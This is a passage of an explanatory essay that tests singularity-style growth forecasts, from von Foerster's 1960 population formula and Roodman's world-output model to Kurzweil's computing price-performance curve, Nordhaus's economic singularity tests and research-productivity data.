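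The 1960 formula predicted world population well for decades. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that it was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections. Stuart Umpleby, who has collected the papers in the debate, lists a 1987 item in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The table compares the formula with approximate actual figures.

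| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Formula, growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% | 1.0% |

Population growth peaked in the 1960s and fell below the formula's rate soon after 1975. The population stayed above the formula's curve until about 1993, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). Anyone who looked only at the population's size would have thought the forecast was succeeding for nearly twenty years after the process behind it had changed. The same could happen with any accelerating trend, so a trend's growth rate gives earlier warning of a change than its level does.

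The formula also had to fail eventually for biological reasons. Under it, the population doubles in about half the time left before doomsday. By mid-2025 the doubling time would be less than nine months, and The Week repeats the demographers' objection that this is shorter than a pregnancy.

A more mathematical reason for caution is that *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola by assuming that each extra person raises everyone's productivity only slightly, which stops being true as the population becomes large. That alone would not prevent the infinity, because the fuller equation without this simplification grows even faster. Something outside the equation has to stop the growth, and in this case people had fewer children.

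### World output and the ancient data

In 2020, David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the same idea to gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He added random shocks to a hyperbolic model, so that a plague or a lucky invention could change the path for centuries. In his best fit, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half, and output becomes infinite in 2047 in the median case. Bellina and colleagues fitted world output since the year 700 with a curve proportional to 1/(t* − t)², where t* is the date when output becomes infinite. In that curve, each doubling raises the growth rate by about 41 per cent, which is close to Roodman's estimate.

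Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods and could explode or collapse, not as a literal prediction. Recent growth has also been too slow to fit his curve well. Leaving out the random shocks, a curve of this shape that becomes infinite in 2047 requires growth of about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019, but actual growth was around 3 per cent. Starting from that lower rate, the same kind of curve would become infinite in about 2080.

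The year 2047 is very close to Kurzweil's 2045, and the milestone and population curves end between 2026 and 2030. These dates do not necessarily confirm one another, because Kurzweil got his from the price of computing. Bellina and colleagues also criticise earlier writers for treating the milestone and population curves as the same process. The number of people grows hyperbolically, whereas for milestones it is the rate that is hyperbolic, and their number rises much more slowly.

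Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued in 2020 that the ancient figures are too poor to support any of these fits. Scholars estimated ancient populations from scattered evidence and filled the gaps by assuming smooth growth. For most of the period, output figures are little more than population multiplied by a guess at average income. Showing that growth was hyperbolic requires evidence that it sped up gradually over thousands of years, and Garfinkel found the data before about 1500 too unreliable to provide this. The data do show that growth was very slow for a long time and became much faster with industry, but several patterns other than a hyperbola also fit that history.

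Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, accept that the ancient data are open to reasonable debate but think that models of accelerating growth still capture the main pattern. They are probably right that growth was faster in 1700 than in 5000 BCE. Garfinkel objects that this is far from enough to establish the shape of the growth curve between those dates.

### Separate eras of growth

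The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2000 that history consists of a few eras of exponential growth, with sudden jumps in the growth rate between them. World output doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial age. The first jump made growth nearly 280 times faster, and the second made it 60 times faster. A third jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

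If world output followed a hyperbola, its growth rate would keep rising, so steady growth since the mid-twentieth century is evidence against that model. In Hanson's account, steady growth is normal within an era and doesn't show whether a new one is near. This makes his account harder to refute. It also rests on two jumps, which give little basis for predicting the size of a third, or whether one will happen.

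In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) found breaks of this kind in population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Growth was roughly exponential until about 3000 BCE and then slowly accelerated. Around 1693 its speed roughly quadrupled, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. A simple hyperbola fits only from about 1700 to 2000.

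The curve that Yakovenko fitted to the data before 1700 becomes infinite in the year 3130, and his curve for the next three centuries does so in 2030. Von Foerster's group had claimed that Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years from the evidence of her time. With Yakovenko's pre-1700 curve, she would have been wrong by more than a thousand years. His ancient figures are open to Garfinkel's criticism too, but the gap between his two dates is at least a reason to doubt that a single law governed all of history.

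Yakovenko's forecast is less convincing than his account of past growth. To keep the hyperbola from reaching infinity, he used a formula from quantum physics that makes the population peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then fall as fast as it rose. The United Nations already put the population at about 8.2 billion in 2025. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) reports that the UN projects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084.

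### Why population left the curve

The departure was fairly clearly due to falling birth rates. Medicine, sanitation and better food supplies had driven the earlier growth by keeping more children alive. As fewer children died, and as contraception and city life spread, families chose to have fewer, so the extra wealth from new ideas no longer produced more people to come up with further ideas.

Alexander (2019) calls 1960 the year the singularity was cancelled. Kremer's model had allowed for population to depart from hyperbolic growth, since he assumed that people have fewer children once they become rich enough. A theory with a mechanism has an advantage over a fitted curve here, because economists could trace the departure to the relationship between income and family size.

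Alexander suggests that AI could restore accelerating growth by turning money into researchers directly, without waiting for anyone to be born and educated. Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar argument for the whole economy, in which growth could pay for more AI workers, who would then produce more growth. Whether that happens depends on how well machines can replace human workers, which can't be inferred from estimates of ancient populations.

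### From a curve to a destiny

Fisher and Severini criticise predicting the future from such curves. In their account, Kurzweil began with computer hardware and ended with a law that covers the universe from the Big Bang to the day when intelligence fills it, turning a selection of past events into a story with a known ending. He calls the Singularity a "destiny" and the spread of order the purpose of technological change.

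They object more specifically that "the model assumes what it tries to explain". A historian has to decide which events mattered before drawing the curve, and the curve then appears to explain why those events happened when they did. This objection is aimed at Modis as well as Kurzweil. S-curves suit animal populations and Internet use, but fitting one to all of history treats very different processes as a single natural phenomenon.

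This criticism is strong against the milestone charts but weaker against Kremer, who used population figures instead of choosing events and specified how one change led to another. Fisher and Severini also go too far when they treat disagreements about technological change as philosophical ones that science may never settle. The population forecast extrapolated a two-thousand-year trend, and forty years of census data were enough to refute it.

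They also worry about the effects of believing that human-level AI is inevitable. A government or company that is certain someone will build it has a reason to get there first, and its efforts make that outcome more likely. They argue that if such AI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors already believed it was. Beliefs could also work against a trend. Von Foerster's group had called for smaller families, averaging just over two children, and by 2026 the world's birth rate was less than half its 1960 level.

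## Long records of technological performance

Progress in computing is easier to measure than historical change, because an addition is the same task in 2025 as in 1950 and old catalogues list what the machines cost. Kurzweil's formula for the price of computing also makes his claim precise enough to test.

### Two histories of computing

Kurzweil based his claim that computing grows faster than exponentially on 49 famous calculators and computers from the twentieth century. On his logarithmic plot, the line for instructions per second per $1,000 curved upwards, as the doubling time fell from three years to one.

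Forty-nine famous machines are a small sample, and some of them became famous for being fast. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) covers 253 devices, from pencil-and-paper arithmetic in 1850 to the personal computers of 2006. It measures computing power relative to a person calculating by hand, who needs about seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers. Nordhaus compared early machines by how fast they added and later ones by how fast they ran standard test programs. To check that changing the tests had not distorted the series, he had an ordinary Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. It was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion times in his index.

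The table converts Nordhaus's rates into doubling times for price-performance, the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and compares them with Kurzweil's formula.

| Period | Nordhaus, doubling time in years | Kurzweil's formula, doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | no clear trend | 4.1 in 1900, 2.4 in 1945 |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
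| 1975–1985 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Nordhaus's rates add up to about 41 doublings between 1945 and 2006, close to the 38 given by Kurzweil's formula. But Kurzweil's curve bends gradually throughout the century, whereas Nordhaus found a sudden break around 1944, a slow decade after 1975 that he couldn't explain, and a second acceleration around 1985.

Kurzweil and Nordhaus disagree most about the years before the Second World War. Kurzweil's formula implies that price-performance rose about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940. Nordhaus found that the best pre-war machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person with a pencil, and that computing had improved at about the same pace as the rest of the economy. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in a contest in Tokyo. Nordhaus warns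 that his pre-war figures are rough, and some estimates differ threefold, but a difference of that size is far too small to explain the gap. The gap probably comes partly from the choice of machines and partly from Nordhaus's inclusion of operating costs.

A broader study supports Kurzweil on acceleration. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined six long series covering data storage, bandwidth and computing speed. For every series, they could reject growth at a constant exponential rate but not growth with shrinking doubling times. This doesn't establish a smooth double exponential, since a single jump in the growth rate, like the one Nordhaus dated to 1944, would also make a constant rate fit badly. Nagy and colleagues also questioned whether such trends could last.

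The price of computing power has fallen faster than the price of computers. By Nordhaus's measure, computing power became 50 to 58 per cent cheaper each year in the decades before 2005, while the American government's price index for computers fell by only 23 per cent a year. In his example, an $809 computer contains a $218 processor. Most of the computer's price covered the case, disk drives, software and assembly, which had not become cheaper as fast as the processor.

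### The 2001 formula after 25 years

Kurzweil's formula gives about 10^16 calculations per second per $1,000 at the start of 2023 and 10^17 at the start of 2026. Under the formula, the figure is by then doubling in just under eleven months.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has estimated the performance and price of the AI chips sold in each quarter since 2023. Its figures are in bit-operations, or operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Dividing by 16 or 8 gives the operations per second on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Neural networks work well with both, although a 16-bit number carries about three decimal digits and an 8-bit number fewer than two.

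| Operations per second per $1,000 | Early 2023 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 1.2 × 10^16 | 1.0 × 10^17 |
| Average AI chip, 16-bit | 3.5 × 10^13 | 8.8 × 10^13 |
| Average AI chip, 8-bit | 7.0 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^14 |
| Shortfall, 16-bit | 340-fold | 1,100-fold |
| Shortfall, 8-bit | 170-fold | 570-fold |

By late 2025 the chips had reached the level that the formula gives for 2016 or 2017. They were about nine years behind, and the gap was growing.

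Some corrections would narrow the gap and others would widen it. Kurzweil's dollars are presumably those of about 2000, when $1,000 was worth about $1,900 in 2025 money, and adjusting for this nearly halves the shortfall. But chip makers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, and simulating one connection in a neural network takes both, which doubles the shortfall again. Epoch AI's figures also understate the gap because its prices cover only the chip, not the rest of the server, and its speeds are theoretical maximums. Nvidia's high profit margins, however, make computing look more expensive than it is to produce. Google's TPU v6e, priced at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, gives about two and a half times as much computing per dollar as the late-2025 average, but still falls short by a factor of more than 200.

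The correction that could matter most comes from Kurzweil, who wrote that his figures from 2000 onwards assumed the simple calculations that neural networks need. He expected these to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional calculations. Multiplying AI chips' performance figures by 100 to reflect this would cut the shortfall in late 2025 to about six- to elevenfold. But these chips are built to do low-precision neural-network arithmetic cheaply, so their figures already include the saving, and the adjustment would count it twice.

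He forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain in about 2023. This can still look roughly right because he later lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power from 2 × 10^16 calculations a second to 10^14, and the average AI chip now delivers more than that per $1,000 at 8-bit precision. At the original estimate, the forecast would come true in the late 2030s if price-performance keeps growing as it has since 2023.

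### Whether the doubling time kept shrinking

Epoch AI found that the performance a dollar buys grew by about 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The uncertainty range is 1.4 to 2.3 years, so even the fastest estimate is much slower than the formula's eleven months. Growth was only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, but performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so data from the second half of the period alone would appear to support Kurzweil.

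Longer comparisons give a similar rate. After adjusting for inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about five and a half times as much as the P100 did when it came out in 2016, and has about 200 times the performance. That is a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar in about nine years, or one doubling every 1.7 years. The formula predicts a nearly 800-fold gain.

Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years for graphics processors in general and every 2.1 years for those used in machine learning. Such figures depend on the numerical precision at which performance is measured. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers throughout, which makes old and new chips comparable but leaves out much of the speed designers have gained at lower precision.

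Growth in computing has slowed since Kurzweil wrote, instead of accelerating as he predicted. If the doubling time had stayed at the 1.2 years that his formula gives for 2000, $1,000 would have bought about 7 × 10^15 operations a second by late 2025, 40 to 80 times more than it did. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), which allowed for cloud computing and new kinds of chip, found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s.

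Kurzweil based the 2045 date partly on $1,000 buying 10^26 calculations a second by the mid-2040s. If computing power per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, that would happen in the early 2090s. Total computing power can grow much faster than computing power per dollar, because companies can spend more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter at 2.5-fold a year, so spending must be growing by about 70 per cent a year, which can't last long.

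### What happened to Moore's law

Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that this number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed his forecast to every two years. That forecast held up very well. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion, an average of one doubling every two years. However, Blackwell joins two very large chips to reach that number. Transistors have also been shrinking more slowly, and Intel took about five years to move from its 2014 manufacturing process to the next one instead of the usual two.

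The more important change came around 2005, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage much as transistors shrank. Until then, smaller transistors had also run faster and needed less voltage, so a chip could hold more of them without getting hotter. Afterward, engineers couldn't keep raising the speed without overheating the chip. Intel's processors went from 16 million cycles a second in 1985 to 3.8 billion in 2004, but twenty years later the fastest had reached only about 6 billion.

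Designers instead used the extra transistors to do more things at once. A graphics processor has thousands of simple units that work in parallel. This suits neural networks, which consist mostly of multiplications that don't depend on one another. Parallel work helps much less when each step needs the result of the previous one. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, even an infinite number of processors can't make it more than ten times faster.

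Lower precision and specialised circuits brought further gains. Circuits for multiplying grids of 16-bit numbers can be roughly ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit ones on the same chip. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that such improvements came on top of a steady rise in 16-bit performance of 36 per cent a year per chip. But the gains from lowering precision are limited, because designers can halve the number of bits only five times between 32 and 1, and recent chips already offer 4-bit arithmetic.

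Kurzweil expected transistor features to be a few atoms wide by 2019, and three-dimensional circuits to provide further gains after that. The "3 nanometres" in the name of a recent manufacturing process is a marketing label rather than a measure of feature size, and the transistor gates are nearly 50 nanometres apart. Manufacturers now stack memory in many layers, as he predicted, but the circuits that do the calculating are still mostly flat. He was right that computing would keep improving in other ways as shrinking became harder, but the new methods have not made it improve faster than before.

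### Moore's law and Wright's law

Kurzweil's law is supposed to apply to all technology. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) ran the widest early test in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They collected 10 to 39 years of cost and production figures for each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They tested several proposed laws by hindcasting, which means fitting a law to the data up to some past year, forecasting the years after it and comparing the forecasts with what happened.

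The two best-known candidates were a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, and Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, because manufacturers learn by making things. If t is time and x is the total number of units ever produced, the two laws are

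Moore: cost = a·e^(−mt)

Wright: cost = b·x^(−w)

Wright's law gave slightly better forecasts, but the difference was small because production of almost every technology in the data had grown exponentially. If x grows as e^(gt), Wright's law becomes cost = b·e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = wg. For example, if every doubling of production cuts cost by a quarter and production doubles every three years, cost falls by about 9 per cent a year under either law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that when one law forecasts badly, the other usually errs in the same direction and by a similar amount.

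When a market stops growing, Moore's law implies that costs keep falling at the same rate, while Wright's law implies that they fall more and more slowly, because each doubling of cumulative production takes longer than the last. Kurzweil's account combines elements of both, since he thinks that growing investment helps to drive progress. If Wright's law holds, an exponential trend needs exponentially growing demand. Nagy and colleagues had too few examples of stagnant production to test this.

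They also concluded that information technology follows the same pattern of improvement as other technologies, only faster. This supports Kurzweil's claim that exponential improvement is common, but makes the claim less impressive. The cost of milk in the United States has also fallen exponentially, but by only about 2 per cent a year, a rate at which it takes 35 years to halve.

### How far trends can be trusted

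Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how wrong an exponential forecast is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by the average rate of improvement plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate instead of cancelling out. In the simplest version, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m years of past changes, grows in proportion to

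τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from estimating the trend with limited data. Successive shocks also tend to go in the same direction, which makes the errors larger. Farmer and Lafond tested the model on more than 6,000 hindcasts of up to 20 years, and it described the spread of errors well.

For transistor prices, with 37 years of past changes, their full formula gives a typical error of about eightfold in a forecast 25 years ahead. Only one forecast in twenty should be off by more than about 70-fold. Kurzweil's forecast for computing is off by several hundredfold after 25 years. That is too much for chance variation around a steady trend, so the acceleration he assumed, or the rate he started from, was probably wrong.

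Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster have larger random shocks, which makes their progress harder to predict. At horizons beyond about 11 years, progress was somewhat slower than forecasts based on past trends, though there is little data for forecasts that long.

This method has worked well for solar panels. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, and the price had been falling by about 10 per cent a year since 1980. Continuing that trend gives about 37 cents in 2024, in 2024 dollars. Modules sold for about 10 cents a watt on the spot market that year, well below the trend but just inside the 95 per cent prediction interval of Farmer and Lafond's model. Coal, by contrast, costs about what it did in 1890. Nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times more expensive, and for several decades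 experts' forecasts were about a third of its actual cost.

DNA sequencing shows how quickly a trend can change. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and $7 million in late 2007. New machines then cut the cost to under $8,000 by late 2011, halving it about every five months. Farmer and Lafond's data give an average decline of 84 per cent a year on a logarithmic scale, the fastest in their list. If the cost had kept falling at that average rate after 2011, a genome would have cost about a dollar by 2022, instead of about $500.

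This fits Kurzweil's picture of one S-curve after another. But the picture is hard to use for forecasting, because nobody looking at the data in 2011 could have known whether the next curve was about to begin.

### Faster and slower fields

Christopher Magee and his colleagues at MIT found that 28 fields improved at rates ranging from about 3 per cent a year for electric motors to about 65 per cent for optical communications. Information technologies generally improve fastest, a pattern that also appears in Farmer and Lafond's list. The median rate in that list is about 6 per cent a year, which halves costs every 12 years.

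| Technology | Average fall in cost per year (logarithmic) | Years for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 84% | 0.8 |
| Hard disks | 58% | 1.2 |
| Transistors | 50% | 1.4 |
| Memory chips | 45% | 1.5 |
| Laser diodes | 36% | 1.9 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 7 |
| Beer (Japan) | 3% | 23 |
| Milk (US) | 2% | 35 |

Whether a technology has improved exponentially can depend on what one measures. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* quotes *The Second Machine Age*, a 2014 book on technology and the economy, as saying that batteries have not improved exponentially because they are chemical devices, not digital ones. That is roughly fair for the energy a battery holds per kilogram, which has risen three- or fourfold since lithium-ion cells went on sale in 1991. But their price per unit of energy fell by about 97 per cent in less than thirty years. This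 fall in price made electric cars affordable, but a battery-powered airliner would need batteries that hold much more energy per kilogram.

MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, agrees that exponential trends are surprisingly common. It also quotes a much bolder claim, that "almost every component of medicine is now an information technology" and therefore improving exponentially. Drug discovery is a serious counterexample. Jack Scannell and colleagues reported in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards. The decline seems to have stopped around 2010, but by then research spending per new drug was about 80 times its 1950 level.

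During those sixty years, chemists became able to test far more compounds, sequencing became cheap and computers became millions of times faster. But a drug still has to work in patients, clinical trials take years, and a new drug has to be better than the cheap older ones doctors can already prescribe. Drug research therefore supports Thorstad's point that one slow step can hold back a whole process.

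### Picking a technology in advance

A list of exponential trends is weak evidence that technologies generally improve exponentially if the trends were picked for being exponential. A fairer test is to choose the technologies before looking at their records, then count how many improved exponentially.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and found a statistically significant fall in cost in 53 of them (80 per cent). Only five, the first five in the table above, became cheaper by more than 12 per cent a year. Most of the technologies therefore improved exponentially, but fewer than one in twelve improved at anything like the speed of computing. A later study by Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Magee used patents to estimate improvement rates for 1,757 fields, which cover nearly all American patents. The estimated rate was below 25 per cent a year in more than 80 per cent of the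 fields.

These odds are probably still too generous for someone choosing a technology in advance. Nagy and colleagues included any technology with at least ten years of unbroken cost and production data, and Farmer and Lafond also chose mainly by availability, but technologies that fail early leave no such records. About two-thirds of Farmer and Lafond's list consists of chemicals and metals, and much of that data comes from a book published in 1972, just before the oil crisis made many chemicals more expensive.

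The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* describes how the US Air Force, in the early 1950s, plotted technological progress, measured by speed, to decide which planes to fund. Aerospace was then one of the fastest-moving fields. Airliners cruised at about 300 kilometres an hour in the mid-1930s and 900 in the late 1950s. If their speed had continued to triple every 22 years, they would now fly at about 27,000 kilometres an hour, nearly fast enough to orbit the Earth. They still cruise at about 900, because air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound and passengers preferred cheaper tickets to faster flights. Other measures, including fuel use, safety and fares, continued to improve.

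Kurzweil chose computing after decades of rapid growth, so its record up to 2001 is weak evidence that he had found a general law. The later record is better evidence because he could not have known it when he made that choice. His formula gives 2.5 billion calculations per second per $1,000 for 2000. From that baseline, price-performance rose 35,000- to 70,000-fold by late 2025, depending on the numerical precision of the calculations, which is far more than a linear projection from 2000 would have predicted.

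## Economic growth and the cost of new ideas

Since 2000 the computing power that $1,000 buys has risen at least 35,000-fold, while the American economy has grown no faster than before. *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, from the American think tank FAI, found that output grew by more than 3.5 per cent in only two of the years between 2002 and 2024: 2004, at the start of a housing bubble, and 2021, after the pandemic recession. Kurzweil conceded in *The Singularity Is Nearer* that this "productivity puzzle" was a sticking point for his thesis.

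Cheap computing can leave most of an economy unchanged when only a small part of it runs on computers, but it can transform the whole economy if computers take over the rest.

### Nordhaus's model

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (working paper 2015, revised 2017, journal version 2021), William Nordhaus, the economist who compiled the long history of computing prices, modelled what separates these two outcomes. In his model, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily businesses replace one input with another. Suppose computing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour. If businesses then use over 1 per cent more of it relative to labour, the elasticity is above 1 and computing takes a growing share of their costs. If they use less than 1 per cent more, computing's share of costs shrinks as it gets cheaper.

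The model has two inputs, labour L and information capital K, whose quality A keeps improving. Output Y pays for new capital at a savings rate s, and capital wears out at a rate δ:

Y = F(A·K, L)

dK/dt = s·Y − δ·K

growth of Y = α·(growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α)·(growth of L)

Here α is capital's share of income. The table shows what happens if effective capital, A·K, rises 10,000-fold while labour stays constant and α starts at 30 per cent.

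| Elasticity of substitution | Capital's share afterwards | Output afterwards (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4% | 3.5 |
| 1 | 30% | 16 |
| 1.25 | 73% | 117 |

With an elasticity of 0.8, no amount of capital could raise output above about 4.2 times its starting level, because the economy would run short of workers.

Nordhaus simulated the last case, with labour constant, A improving by 10 per cent a year and an elasticity of 1.25. If capital starts with 30 per cent of income and grows as fast as output, the growth formula gives about 4.3 per cent a year, rising to 10 per cent when capital's share reaches one half. The extra output buys more capital, which raises capital's share again. In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share passes 80 per cent, and it exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years. Innovation does not speed up, because A improves at the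 same rate throughout. Eventually the growth rate itself rises by about 10 per cent a year, so output follows a double exponential, as computing does in Kurzweil's formula.

In this simulation, workers' share of income falls almost to zero, but total output grows so fast that they still become rich. By year 80, their wages are rising by 200 per cent a year.

Nordhaus also asked whether consumers could speed up growth by spending more on the goods that improve fastest. Across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, spending instead shifted slightly away from the goods whose prices fell fastest, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who noticed that spending drifts towards whatever is hard to produce more efficiently. Farming is the classic example. Harford (2025) points out in *If AI lifts off, will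 living standards follow?* that farming has become so productive, and food so small a part of spending, that doubling farm productivity again would barely raise GDP.

### The six tests

If the economy were heading for a singularity of this kind, several statistics should already be moving in the direction the theory predicts. Nordhaus checked six predictions against American data that end in 2015 or slightly earlier.

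| Prediction | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Close to 1, and too uncertain to place on either side | Ambiguous |
| 2. Productivity growth speeds up | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| 3. Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive; threshold around 2100 |
| 4. Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Ratio slowly falling since 1960 | Negative |
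| 5. Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Rising, mainly through software and other intellectual property | Positive; threshold over a century away |
| 6. Unmeasured gains from computing appear as faster productivity growth in other industries | No broad rise | Negative |

The thresholds for the two passing tests come from the simulation, in which growth takes off once capital's share reaches 80 per cent. Nordhaus extended recent trends to those thresholds and arrived at 2100, give or take 20 years. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the 2021 version also covered the price of capital goods and wages. Neither supported the singularity thesis, because capital other than computers was getting cheaper only slowly and wage growth was slowing.

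Newer figures barely change the result of test 2. The Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije* reports that American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, compared with about 3 per cent a year in the computer boom around 2000. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's productivity measure, which removes the effect of working people and machines harder, rose by only 0.2 per cent over the year. Quarterly productivity figures fluctuate a lot, so neither number rules out a modest gain from AI.

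Test 3 still passes, though capital's share of income is rising slowly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of income in non-farm business at about 54 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. That leaves about 46 per cent for capital, which Nordhaus defines broadly as all income except pay for work. If capital's share rose by half a percentage point a year, it would reach 80 per cent in the 2090s. Nordhaus warned that nobody fully understood why the share was rising, and that part of the rise could come from housing or measurement errors.

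The most striking change since Nordhaus's paper is in investment, which bears on tests 4 and 5. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) puts the cost of the AI build-out at $2.4 trillion, or roughly 8 per cent of a year's American output. Nordhaus projected the share of information capital from its growth between 1960 and 2012, so spending on this scale could bring the threshold much closer. But AI chips become obsolete within a few years, so companies have to keep buying them to maintain the stock, and a brief boom would raise information capital's share only temporarily.

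### Hanson's criticism

Robin Hanson, who divided history into eras of exponential growth, thought the evidence was even worse for the model than Nordhaus had said. In the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, he argued that the best estimates put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital below 1, not just close to it. An elasticity below 1 would rule out the acceleration.

He did not conclude that a singularity is impossible, because the data had rejected only one model among many. He asked whether anyone could find another simple model that fitted better. His earlier paper, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), models an economy with two modes of growth. People's preference for spending now rather than later limits investment in the familiar slow mode, while only the world's total wealth limits it in the fast mode. He expected the switch to the fast mode in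 about 150 years. An economy that can switch modes need not show the gradual trends Nordhaus looked for.

Another weakness of the extrapolations is that they assume capital will replace labour about as easily as it did between 1960 and 2015, when most machines could do only part of a job. Nordhaus saw no reason why the elasticity of substitution should stay constant. If software became able to do a whole job, the elasticity could rise well above 1 within a few years, and the earlier trend in capital's share would not have predicted this. The tests are therefore good evidence that no economic singularity had begun by 2015, but weak evidence that one is a century away.

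### Research effort and Moore's law

AI could also speed up growth by producing new ideas, even if it replaced few workers outside research. How much difference this would make depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), using a simple ratio:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

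The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers, so it includes spending on equipment as well as people.

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. By 2014, keeping the number of transistors on a chip growing by about 35 per cent a year took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed about one-eighteenth as much growth.

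The steady doubling that Kurzweil treats as a property of technology therefore depended on research effort that was itself doubling about every ten years. Transistor numbers doubled some 21 times over the period, so the 18-fold fall in researchers' effectiveness works out at only about 13 per cent per doubling. On these figures, if the industry had stopped adding researchers, the doubling time would have grown from two years to nearly five after two decades. In the feedback equation, p would be about 0.8, below the value of 1 that Kurzweil assumes.

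Other fields look similar. Across the American economy, Bloom and his co-authors found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had slowed. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* adds that the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 without a matching gain in productivity growth.

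The percentage gain per researcher fell even though the number of transistors each engineer helped to add soared. An engineer in 2014 helped to add billions of transistors to a chip, while one in 1971 helped to add a few thousand. One could object that the ratio is therefore unfair to modern engineers, but it uses percentage gains because exponential growth depends on them.

Automated research would change the result because computers could do the researchers' work. Suppose, as an extreme case, that AI systems did all chip research and that their number rose in proportion to computing power. Each doubling of computing power would double the number of researchers and make each one 13 per cent less effective, so research would go about 1.75 times as fast. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take 14 months and the one after that eight months, and infinitely many doublings would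 fit into five years. This could not happen in practice, since a chip factory alone takes several years to build, but the example shows that progress could accelerate even as ideas became harder to find.

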